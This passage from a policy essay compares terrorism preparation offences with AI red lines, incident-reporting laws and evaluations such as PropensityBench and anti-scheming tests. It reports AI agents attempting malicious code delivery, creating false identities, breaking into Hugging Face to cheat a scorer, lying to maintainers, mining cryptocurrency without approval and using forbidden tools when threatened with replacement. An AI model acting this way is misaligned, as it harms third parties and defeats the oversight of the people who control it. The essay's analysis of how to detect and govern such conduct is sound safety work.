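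Boular had not come close to carrying out either plan. Police had taken her passport, and she had no weapons for an attack on the museum. An English court would not have found an attempt, and even a court using the substantial-step test would probably have hesitated to find one. However, she had discussed guns and grenades in messages to the fighter, and after his death she told an undercover officer posing as an extremist that she wanted to go ahead. The evidence that she intended an attack was therefore much stronger than the evidence that she had begun one. The judge sentenced her to life in prison, with a minimum of 13 years.

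After Boular's arrest, her older sister Rizlaine took up the idea of an attack. Rizlaine toured the area around Parliament by car with their mother and bought knives, and police arrested her soon afterwards. She pleaded guilty under section 5 to preparing a knife attack. Under the substantial-step test she could well have been guilty of attempt, because the drive looks like reconnaissance. Under the English law of attempt her conduct was probably still preparation, like Geddes's in the school. Section 5 let the police treat her as a serious offender without waiting for her to approach a victim.

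Listing the acts in the charge is good practice for AI incidents too. A reviewer who says an agent was "preparing an attack" should have to name the actions that count as preparation, so that others can check whether each has an innocent explanation.

### Closeness as a matter of sentencing

Section 5 covers conduct as different as a relationship and a nearly finished bomb, so courts need a way to rank offences by seriousness. In *Kahar & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2016), five Court of Appeal judges set out six levels. The court had previously declined to give such guidance because the offence covered so many kinds of conduct. The levels depend largely on how much harm the offender intended and how close he had come to doing it. The highest level covers people whose acts amount to attempted mass murder or fall just short of it, and they can expect a life sentence with a minimum of several decades.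 The lowest includes, for example, people who never set out to join a terrorist group abroad, and they might serve a few years.

The judges asked many of the same questions as courts that apply the tests for attempt, but they asked them after conviction. The sentencing guideline that replaced *Kahar* in 2018 is even closer to those tests. Its highest level of culpability covers offenders who were so nearly ready that they would very likely have gone ahead if nobody had arrested them, which is almost the probable-desistance test. Parliament had removed closeness from the definition of the crime, but the courts still used it to decide how severe the sentence should be.

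Grading offences by seriousness is fair, however, only if the sentence for each grade is fair. 2 Hare Court (2017), a set of London barristers' chambers, describes how the draft guideline treated the least serious section 5 offences more harshly than *Kahar* had. These offences included giving minor help to others and making plans with little or no chance of success. The drafters argued that the threat to society had grown. A greater threat is a reason to watch for such conduct more closely, but it does little to show that a person with a hopeless plan deserves more punishment than before.

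### Germany, Australia and the United States

Section 89a of the German Criminal Code, added in 2009, makes it a crime to prepare a serious act of violence that endangers the state. Unlike the British law, which covers any preparatory conduct, it applies only to listed kinds of preparation, such as training with weapons or explosives and obtaining certain dangerous materials. The basic penalty is six months to ten years in prison.

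In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whether this went too far and upheld the law, but required that the accused be firmly resolved to commit the violent act. Someone who collects explosives while merely accepting that he might use them is not guilty. Someone who has resolved to attack can be guilty even if he is undecided about the time, place and victims, because the court treated whether he will attack as a separate question from how he will do it.

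That distinction is useful for AI agents, and re-running an agent is one way to measure its resolve. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it settled on the malicious Python package, it usually went ahead, so its resolve was fairly firm even though it had not worked out how to get an account. But it may have been resolved to attack only what it thought was a simulation.

Australia's law is broader. Section 101.6 of its Criminal Code punishes any act "in preparation for, or planning, a terrorist act", with a maximum of life imprisonment. The leading case concerns Faheem Lodhi, a Sydney architect who was sentenced to 20 years. He had used the name of an invented company to ask about the price of chemicals that could be used in explosives, and had obtained maps of the electricity supply system. In Lodhi v R (2006), the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that prosecutors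 did not have to prove that he had settled on a particular target. Chief Justice Spigelman explained that Parliament had meant to cover people who had not yet decided exactly what they would do.

The Australian approach would not cover an agent like ROME, which mined cryptocurrency for no known purpose, because prosecutors still have to prove that the preparation was for terrorism of some kind. Lodhi's plan was vague, but the chemicals, the maps and the handwritten bomb recipes all pointed to an explosion.

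American prosecutors can often get similar results from ordinary attempt law. In April 2017 FBI agents arrested Laith Alebbini at an airport near Cincinnati as he walked towards the security checkpoint with a boarding pass. His ticket was to Jordan, but he planned to leave the airport during a stop in Turkey and travel to Syria to join Islamic State. In United States v. Alebbini (2020), the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction for attempting to provide material support, namely himself, to a terrorist organisation. He received a 15-year sentence.

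Alebbini was close to completing the crime prosecutors had charged him with, even though he was far from hurting anyone. Congress had already made it a crime to join a terrorist group, so a court only had to ask whether he had taken a substantial step towards joining. When a law punishes an early step towards harm, an attempt at that step can begin even earlier. Similarly, if a company makes acquiring an unapproved server a red line for AI agents and also prohibits attempts, an agent could break the rules by opening a price list.

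| Law | What the person must do | What the person must intend |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 5 | Any conduct in preparation | Terrorism, or helping another person to commit it |
| Germany, section 89a | One of the listed kinds of preparation | A serious act of violence, with a firm resolve to commit it |
| Australia, section 101.6 | Any act in preparation or planning | A terrorist act, though not a particular one |
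| United States, attempted material support | A substantial step towards giving the support | To support a group known to be involved in terrorism |

### Mass killings without an ideology

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Investigators did not find that he was trying to advance a cause, so the killings were not terrorism in law, and a person who planned a similar attack alone would not be guilty under section 5. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has pointed out that if police found such a person's written plan for a massacre, they might have no offence to charge.

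UK ministers announced in July 2025 that they would create an offence for people who plan an attack without an ideology. The BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier* reports that Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, wanted police to be able to arrest such people long before they could act. In an April 2026 statement to Parliament, the government claimed that for these people "there is no crime on the statute book". This overstates the gap, because two people who plan a massacre together are guilty of conspiracy and a person who makes a bomb is guilty of an explosives offence. The government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) more accurately describe the gap as concerning lone individuals who take preparatory steps. The notes include the new offence in a planned National Security Bill and promise safeguards so that it covers "only those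 who pose a genuine risk to the public".

The offence was still a proposal in July 2026, two years after the attack, when the UK government responded to the public inquiry into the murders and again said it would legislate.

There is a good case for the change. Parliament accepted section 5 because mass killing is so grave and waiting is so dangerous, and neither reason depends on the killer's politics. But requiring an ideological motive also limits who can be prosecuted. Without that requirement, prosecutors will have to distinguish people who are planning a massacre from the larger number who fantasise about one.

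That could be hard, judging by the government's figures. Prevent, a British programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism, received 469 referrals from April 2024 to March 2025 for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks where no other ideology was listed. The number rose from 82 in one quarter to 279 in the next, around the time of Rudakubana's sentencing. Teachers and social workers had probably become more alert, since the number of would-be killers is unlikely to have more than tripled in three months.

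### The case for intervening early

Defenders of preparation offences usually point to the gravity of the harm, the fact that nobody can reverse it and the danger of waiting. A simple calculation shows how these reasons fit together. Suppose that an overseer sees an early warning sign and thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent is heading towards a harm of size *H*. If the overseer waits for better evidence, there is a chance *q* that a harmful run will do its damage before anyone can stop it. If the overseer pauses the agent now and it turns out to be innocent, the pause costs *C*. Leaving other costs aside, pausing now is better if

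*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose *p* is 1% and *q* is 5%, perhaps because investigators are watching closely. Acting now is then justified only if the harm would be at least about 1,980 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. If the agent works so fast that *q* is 50%, the harm needs to be only about 198 times as bad. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why speed strengthens the case for an early red line, and why the case is still weak for minor harms.

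The calculation is much less suitable for deciding whom to imprison. *C* would then include locking up an innocent person, and most people believe the state may not do that merely because the expected benefits are greater. Critics of preparation offences are mainly concerned with this difference between preventing harm and punishing people.

### The critics

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, in *Preventive Justice* (2014), accept that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, but worry that preparation offences can turn innocent acts into crimes through inferred intent. Buying a map is not wrong, but if the evidence of intention is weak, a jury may convict someone largely because of who he is or what he reads. A prosecutor may also reason in a circle, arguing that the accused bought the map for an attack because he is a terrorist, and that he must be a terrorist because he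 bought the map.

Victor Tadros, in *Justice and Terrorism* (2007), objects to laws so broad that harmless people have to rely on officials not to prosecute them. The UK Supreme Court expressed a similar concern in R v Gul (2013) about the breadth of the legal definition of terrorism. The objection applies more strongly to the British offence of possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist than to section 5, because prosecutors do not have to prove any terrorist purpose for the possession offence. Section 5's intention requirement protects most harmless people, provided that juries can identify intention reliably.

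In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch examine conduct that leads to harm only if somebody makes a further choice. If that choice belongs to the person who engaged in the conduct, punishing him for what he might do treats him as though he could not decide against it. A law that makes a would-be bomber a criminal as soon as he buys a battery also removes one of his reasons to abandon the plan.

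The objection is good, but it is weaker for someone who has firmly resolved to kill and begun to act on it, since he has already done something that other people could reasonably resent. Germany's law deals with the objection better than Britain's. German courts may reduce or waive the punishment of a person who voluntarily gives up the preparation and removes or substantially reduces any danger he has caused. Section 5 has no such provision, so a British suspect who throws away his materials depends on prosecutors or the judge to give him credit.

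### Conditions for an early red line

In the terrorism laws, legislatures made an exception to the normal rule for only a few very serious crimes. An AI red line that relies on this precedent to halt an agent at the first sign of preparation should therefore cover only a short list of grave harms, such as making a weapon that could kill large numbers of people or disabling a power grid. A developer might add an agent copying itself beyond anyone's control, because that could be impossible to undo.

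Most of the 2026 incidents would not qualify, because Mythos 5 was trying to get login credentials and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. Simple rules about internet access, messages and the use of resources an agent was not granted suit such cases better, including the case of the agent that may be planning to copy customer records from the company's network.

An overseer should also have evidence of purpose besides the ambiguous act itself. In Safaa Boular's case, this was her messages. For an agent, it could be a plan in its reasoning trace, a request to another agent or the results of re-runs. If an agent working for a biology laboratory orders a piece of DNA, the order is not enough to show that it is preparing a weapon. A reviewer has much more reason for concern if the agent also split the order between suppliers to avoid their safety checks. Without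 such evidence, an overseer can still ask the user about the order, but should not record it as preparation for an attack.

The response should become more severe as the evidence gets stronger and the harm gets closer. *Kahar* does this within a single offence, but British authorities also have measures short of prosecution, such as TPIMs, which can restrict where terrorism suspects live and whom they contact. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet* says TPIMs and similar tools are often unsuitable for young people, who made up 20% of the Security Service's casework in October 2025, up from 13% a year earlier. The Act therefore introduced youth diversion orders, which let a court restrict a young person's conduct without convicting them of a terrorist offence. An AI developer has even more options, from asking the agent a question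 to withdrawing the model.

Finally, someone other than the person who made the decision should review it. A section 5 prosecution in England needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and a jury has to be sure of the defendant's intention. Hall reviews how the terrorism laws work, and the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) covers arrests, their outcomes and the oversight of official powers. For AI agents, reviewers should be able to lift a mistaken pause quickly. The developer should also record how many pauses were justified and change any rule that mainly stops legitimate work. Otherwise, as the reaction to Southport suggests, the developer is likely to expand the rule after every alarming incident without noticing that some of the additions achieve little.

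### What a pause changes

Several of the critics' objections are weaker when the response is to pause the agent, because a pause carries no blame and the overseer can usually lift it with little loss. Simester and von Hirsch's concern about respecting a person's capacity to choose does not obviously apply to an AI agent, though it might if agents have interests of their own. The lost chance to desist also matters less, because the overseer can learn a good deal about what the agent would have done by re-running it.

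Ashworth and Zedner's problem with inferred intent remains, because a reviewer can reason in a circle about an agent's intent as easily as a jury can about a person's. Tadros's problem with discretion also remains, because a developer that writes a vague rule against "preparing serious harm" could apply it strictly to small customers and leniently to large ones. Publishing the list of harms and the kinds of evidence that count would make such uneven enforcement easier to detect.

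A red line drawn early also still burdens legitimate users, mostly people whose work resembles the early stages of an attack. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus spreads, and an engineer who protects a power grid has to look for ways to disable it. Since innocent probing is far more common than harmful probing, an early red line will interrupt many such people for each attacker it stops. Some interruptions will be expensive, and a few could be dangerous, for example if an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system. Developers can reduce the harm, though not eliminate it, by verifying specialist users in advance and by letting an agent reach a safe stopping point.

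Sometimes the purpose behind an agent's preparations is the user's. If an agent orders dangerous materials because a person told it to, the evidence that it was preparing an attack is also evidence against that person. Pausing the agent is still a mild response, but reporting the user to the police is a serious one, because an innocent researcher could be investigated over an ordinary order that a monitor misread. A developer should therefore have evidence of the user's intent before making a report, and the agent's plan may not show what the user intended.

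## What AI rules and tests count before harm occurs

Terrorism laws punish preparation because legislatures thought it too dangerous to wait for harm, but the legislatures that wrote AI laws in 2025 and 2026 mostly chose to wait. Three American states require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but most of these involve death, injury or damage on a very large scale. Laboratory tests of AI models and proposed international red lines often apply before such harm occurs.

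### California's critical safety incidents

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law requires these developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one caused by a loss of control of the model and the other by somebody stealing, altering or gaining access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

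The remaining kind doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer relies on. The phrase "to subvert" implies a purpose, and the wording doesn't require the deception to work, so this part of the definition resembles the law of attempt. However, the conduct must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a demanding condition. A model that disabled a log to hide a coding shortcut would probably not meet it.

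The definition of catastrophic risk also borrows from criminal law. It includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that either is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording avoids the question of whether a model can commit a crime, but leaves open whether an official must find something like the intent a human thief would need, or only the outward conduct.

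A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour duty concerns future harm, but it applies only once an event already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

### When a test reaches real systems

California does not require developers to report deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption is sensible because developers deliberately give models chances to deceive them, and having to report every positive result would discourage them from looking. The harm-based parts of the definition have no such exemption, so developers would have to report a test that killed someone.

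In the 2026 incidents, tests unexpectedly reached real systems, but the exemption has limited relevance to most of them. It covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. A hacking exercise is designed to elicit hacking, and a developer could not rely on the exemption merely because the deception took place during a test of something else. But Mythos 5 did not clearly deceive Anthropic in the PyPI run, and the agent on GitHub lied to the project's maintainers, while California's list does not include lying to third parties.

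The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting the definition, because hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool a scorer that they believed OpenAI was using. The benchmark was not designed to elicit that behavior, so the exemption would probably not apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents did not subvert any monitoring because the scorer did not exist, which raises the same problem as a threat to a fictional executive. It could also argue that cheating on a benchmark did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, although that is harder to argue when the agents broke into another company to cheat.

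The exemption is hardest to apply when a test is designed to elicit deception. Suppose a developer tells an agent to secretly disable a simulated monitor, and because of a faulty setting the agent disables the company's real one. The better reading is that the exemption does not cover disabling the real monitor, because it exists to protect controlled testing and the developer had lost control of the test by then. The statute does not settle the point, however. One could also read it to exempt everything in the run, since it all happened in the context of the evaluation, and a developer deciding whether to report its own mistake has an obvious reason to prefer that reading.

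### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature first approved a broader rule. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered some of the 2026 incidents without a finding of deception. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature replaced that rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains California's four-part definition almost word for word, including the exemption for tests. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

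The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies the definition too. Both states require a report within 72 hours of when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days, starting when the developer discovers the incident. Whether a model was trying to subvert its developer's controls is often uncertain for weeks, so a Californian developer could say that it had not yet "discovered" an incident while it was still investigating. Reasonable belief is closer to what police need for an arrest than to what a jury needs for a conviction, which is about right for a confidential report.

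The European Union covers more kinds of incident. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose title refers to general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to reporting serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
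| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, although nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Although the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, the Code gives such breaches their own deadline, which would make little sense if they did not count.

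A failed attack counts as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss alone does not start any of these deadlines, but it can require the company to update the model's safety report and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. If a serious incident happens, the company must also report any patterns connected with it, such as data on near misses.

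Near misses and attempts overlap only partly. The malicious code that a GitHub maintainer refused was a near miss and, if the agent knew what it was doing, also an attempt. An agent that almost wipes a hospital's records through a typing error has had a near miss without attempting anything. The threat to the fictional Kyle Johnson was arguably an attempt, but it was not a near miss, because there was no real person to hurt. Under a rule about near misses, a reviewer would not need to establish what the agent wanted, but the rule would leave out some of the best evidence of what a model is disposed to do.

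Other definitions also cover events that caused no harm. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, according to a summary by the trade association techUK. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

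Under the EU Code, a model's tendencies do count when a company assesses risk in advance. The Code's list of possible sources of serious risk includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have, or to other people's protected interests. This is an objective standard, like the one Ayres and Balkin propose. It would fit the case of Opus 4.7, which carelessly believed it had permission, better than any test of purpose would.

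### Red lines on ability and on conduct

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines for AI. Chinese and Western scientists issued it in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under the line on self-replication, no system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and help. This forbids the ability itself, so a system that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never tried, while one that tried but was incapable of it would not. The lines on cyberattacks and on deceiving designers or regulators also use "be able to".

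The line on power is different because it forbids actions based on their purpose, whether or not the system gains any power. Under it, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This covers attempts and probably a good deal of preparation. Opening an account or renting a server could count if the system did it to gain influence. But "unduly" is not defined, and the purpose would be hard to prove. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's servers, increased its resources in a way nobody had approved, yet no investigator knows whether it was trying to increase its power.

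*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a sympathetic summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, blurs this difference. It describes the statement as a call to prohibit developing systems that can replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators, which turns the rule about power into a rule about ability as well. This is a large change in practice, because almost any capable agent can seek power in some sense.

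The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but does not specify any. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes examples from the call's organisers. These would prohibit deploying systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation, and developing systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. The rules apply to developers, not the AI systems. A developer would break them before its system had attempted or prepared anything, much as a person can be guilty of possessing explosives without planning to use them.

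Rules of this kind are easier to verify than rules about purpose, but they do not help an overseer decide whether a permitted agent has misbehaved. A World Economic Forum (2025) article on behavioural red lines gives examples that would help more, including unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. As worded, those examples forbid completed acts, so a drafter would still have to add attempts.

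Governments are unlikely to reach the agreement the Global Call wants by the end of the year. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, backed the idea in September. Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). But Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a new target for countries to develop a shared framework within a year. He also wants more transparency about near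 misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Company thresholds and disclosure

AI companies' published safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in areas such as biology and hacking. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework take a similar approach to deception, proposing extra monitoring once a model reasons well enough that it might undermine human control, whether or not it has tried to.

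State law reinforces this approach. California requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though the framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Illinois will require substantially the same from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. None of the three states requires a behavioural red line.

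A company that voluntarily adopts a red line could still be bound by it. California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a red line in the framework becomes a legal duty. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check compliance every year from 2028. Companies therefore have a reason to word red lines carefully, and perhaps to leave them out.

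The companies look more at conduct in their internal monitoring. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour by severity, and Anthropic now halts a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. The companies still largely decide whether outsiders learn about such events. Anthropic published its incidents, while Google did not disclose Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked. On the known facts, none of the state definitions would clearly have required Google to file a report, since nobody was hurt and Gemini apparently did not deceive Google.

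The public may never learn the details of a reportable incident. All three states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws and will instead publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report doubtful cases, but it may also prevent engineers at other companies from learning which safeguard failed.

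### Tests that score the attempt

Laboratory tests usually cannot make failure depend on actual harm, because the people and systems in them are simulated. In *PropensityBench* (2025), researchers from Scale AI and several universities gave about a dozen models nearly 6,000 tasks in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and self-proliferation. Each model had a safe tool and a harmful one, and its instructions made clear that the harmful one was off limits. The safe tool kept failing, while messages put the model under growing pressure, for example by shortening its deadline or threatening to replace it. A model failed the test if it tried to use the harmful tool, even though the tool did nothing.

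This scoring rule is close to the last-act test, because the model has nothing left to do once it has called the tool. A model that wrote a plan to use the tool and then decided against it would pass. The rule also makes knowledge relatively easy to establish, since the model had read that the tool was forbidden.

Under pressure, the models used the harmful tool in an average of about 47% of scenarios, compared with 19% without pressure. The rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but still stated that they were forbidden, the average rose to 64%. Some of the models' restraint therefore seems to have depended on how bad the tool sounded rather than on whether they were allowed to use it. Because the pressure raises the problem of entrapment, the 19% figure is better evidence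 of what the models do in ordinary conditions.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tested for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They counted attempts even if nobody was deceived. Across 26 evaluations, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about a set of rules against scheming, the rate fell to 0.4%.

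This rule is harder to apply than PropensityBench's because the word "deliberately" requires the scorer to distinguish a lie from a mistake, often using the reasoning trace. The fall to 0.4% probably overstates the improvement, because the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

The 2026 tests use other thresholds. Järviniemi and colleagues reported that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In Anthropic's simulations, creating a false identity was enough for a run to count as severely harmful, and 82% of Mythos 5's runs did. The scenarios also differed, so the scoring rules do not explain the whole gap. But creating a false identity is often preparation for an attack, so comparing the two percentages directly would mean comparing attempts with a mixture of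 attempts and preparation.

The table compares these instruments. "Mental element" means what the model must have intended or known.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Must harm occur? | Mental element | Does conduct in a test count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, harm-based parts | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm | Yes | None | Yes |
| The same laws, deception part | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | No, but catastrophic risk must increase | Purpose, by implication | Not if the test was designed to elicit it |
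| EU Code, serious incidents | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, though a breach is enough | None | No exemption for tests |
| EU Code, near misses | A serious incident that could have happened | No | None | No exemption for tests |
| IDAIS, self-replication | Being able to replicate without human approval | No | None | Yes, as evidence of ability |
| IDAIS, power | Acting to increase power unduly | No | Purpose | Not specified |
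| Global Call, organisers' examples | Developing or deploying certain systems | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Company capability thresholds | A measured ability | No | None | Yes, as evidence of ability |
| PropensityBench | Trying to use a forbidden tool | No | The model has read that the tool is forbidden | Applies only to tests |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Withholding or distorting information | No | Deliberateness | Applies only to tests |

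### Choosing when to act

A rule that applies only after harm occurs is the easiest to apply consistently. Officials can usually agree on whether somebody died, they don't need a theory of what the model intended, and companies have few false alarms to report. This suits a government office that has to compare reports from many developers. The drawback is that officials learn about dangerous behavior only after it has caused harm. Under the harm-based parts of the state definitions, hundreds of agents could break into a company and the incident would not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the losses were modest.

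Acting on attempts provides evidence earlier and reduces the influence of luck. It also gives reviewers the hardest job, because they must infer the agent's aim from a trace that may be incomplete. Companies can dispute these findings almost indefinitely, and a regulator with a small staff may not be able to argue back.

Acting on preparation makes most sense for the few harms that would be enormous and irreversible, for the same reasons legislatures wrote the terrorism laws. If the rule also covered lesser harms, reviewers would spend most of their time on innocent scientists and engineers.

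Supporters of capability thresholds go further and argue that rules triggered by any conduct act too late. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them, and the first bad act anyone sees could be irreversible. Developers can instead measure ability before release and prepare safeguards in time. This is a good argument for having thresholds, but conduct still matters. In PropensityBench, more capable models were only slightly safer. Although o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the leading models of their time, one used forbidden tools more than seven times as often as the other. A rule based on ability alone would have treated them much the same.

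The disagreement is partly about how well tests predict behaviour in use. If they predict it well, a developer can safely give more freedom to models that rarely attempt harm; otherwise, it is safer to judge models by what they are able to do. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, says that red lines can define unacceptable risks and that monitoring incidents provides the evidence to refine and enforce them. Such monitoring could also show how well tests predict behaviour, but only if it included failed attempts, because serious harms are probably too rare to provide much evidence.

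### A sample clause

A company that wanted to act on attempts could adapt the substantial-step test. The following clause covers attempts to take data:

1. An agent crosses this line if it takes a substantial step towards moving protected data to a place its operator has not approved.
2. A step is substantial only if it is outside the agent's scope, agents on similar tasks seldom take it, and it strongly corroborates a purpose of moving the data.
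3. A reviewer who finds that purpose must state the evidence, including at least one item besides the step itself. If the agent noticed a serious risk that the data were real and protected but went ahead, the reviewer treats it as having known.
4. A step counts even if it fails. It also counts in a test, unless the test was designed to elicit it and all its effects stayed inside the test.
5. A written plan, a check of the agent's own permissions or the use of an approved resource does not cross the line by itself.
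6. The operator pauses the agent during the review. If the agent has crossed the line, the operator ends the run, cancels the agent's credentials and reports the event within 72 hours.

Item 3 draws on R v Khan, the English case that accepted recklessness about circumstances, so that an agent like Mythos 5 could not avoid the rule by calling everything a simulation. Item 4 closes the gap in California's exemption by ending the protection once a test affects anything outside the test.

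Suppose that while writing its sales report, the agent in the company's network packs the whole customer table into an encrypted file and leaves it in a temporary folder. Its operator allowed it to read the table and never mentioned copies. A thief would do this before sending the records out, but a careful assistant might also do it to make a backup.

The clause probably does not apply. It is unclear from the instructions whether a local copy was outside the agent's scope, and the act is not rare enough in ordinary runs. To use invented figures, if 1 run in 1,000 has a harmful aim, and agents make such a file in 60% of harmful runs and 2% of ordinary ones, only about 3% of the runs with the file are harmful. The operator should ask why the agent made the file, and delete it if the report does not need it.

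Suppose the operator had prohibited copies and the agent named the file to look like a system log. If agents do this in 30% of harmful runs and 0.01% of ordinary ones, about 75% of the runs in which it happens are harmful. Many reviewers would want to call this an attempt, but under item 3 they would need something more, such as a message asking another agent for an upload address. They could re-run the agent with the report's figures supplied to see whether it made the file for the report, but they would still need evidence that it meant to send the file out.

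Requiring this extra evidence protects a harmless agent that names files oddly, but gathering it takes time. Re-running an agent may take hours, while uploading the file could take seconds. The clause is therefore safe to use only if something else, such as a block on unapproved outside connections, keeps the records in place until the reviewers finish.
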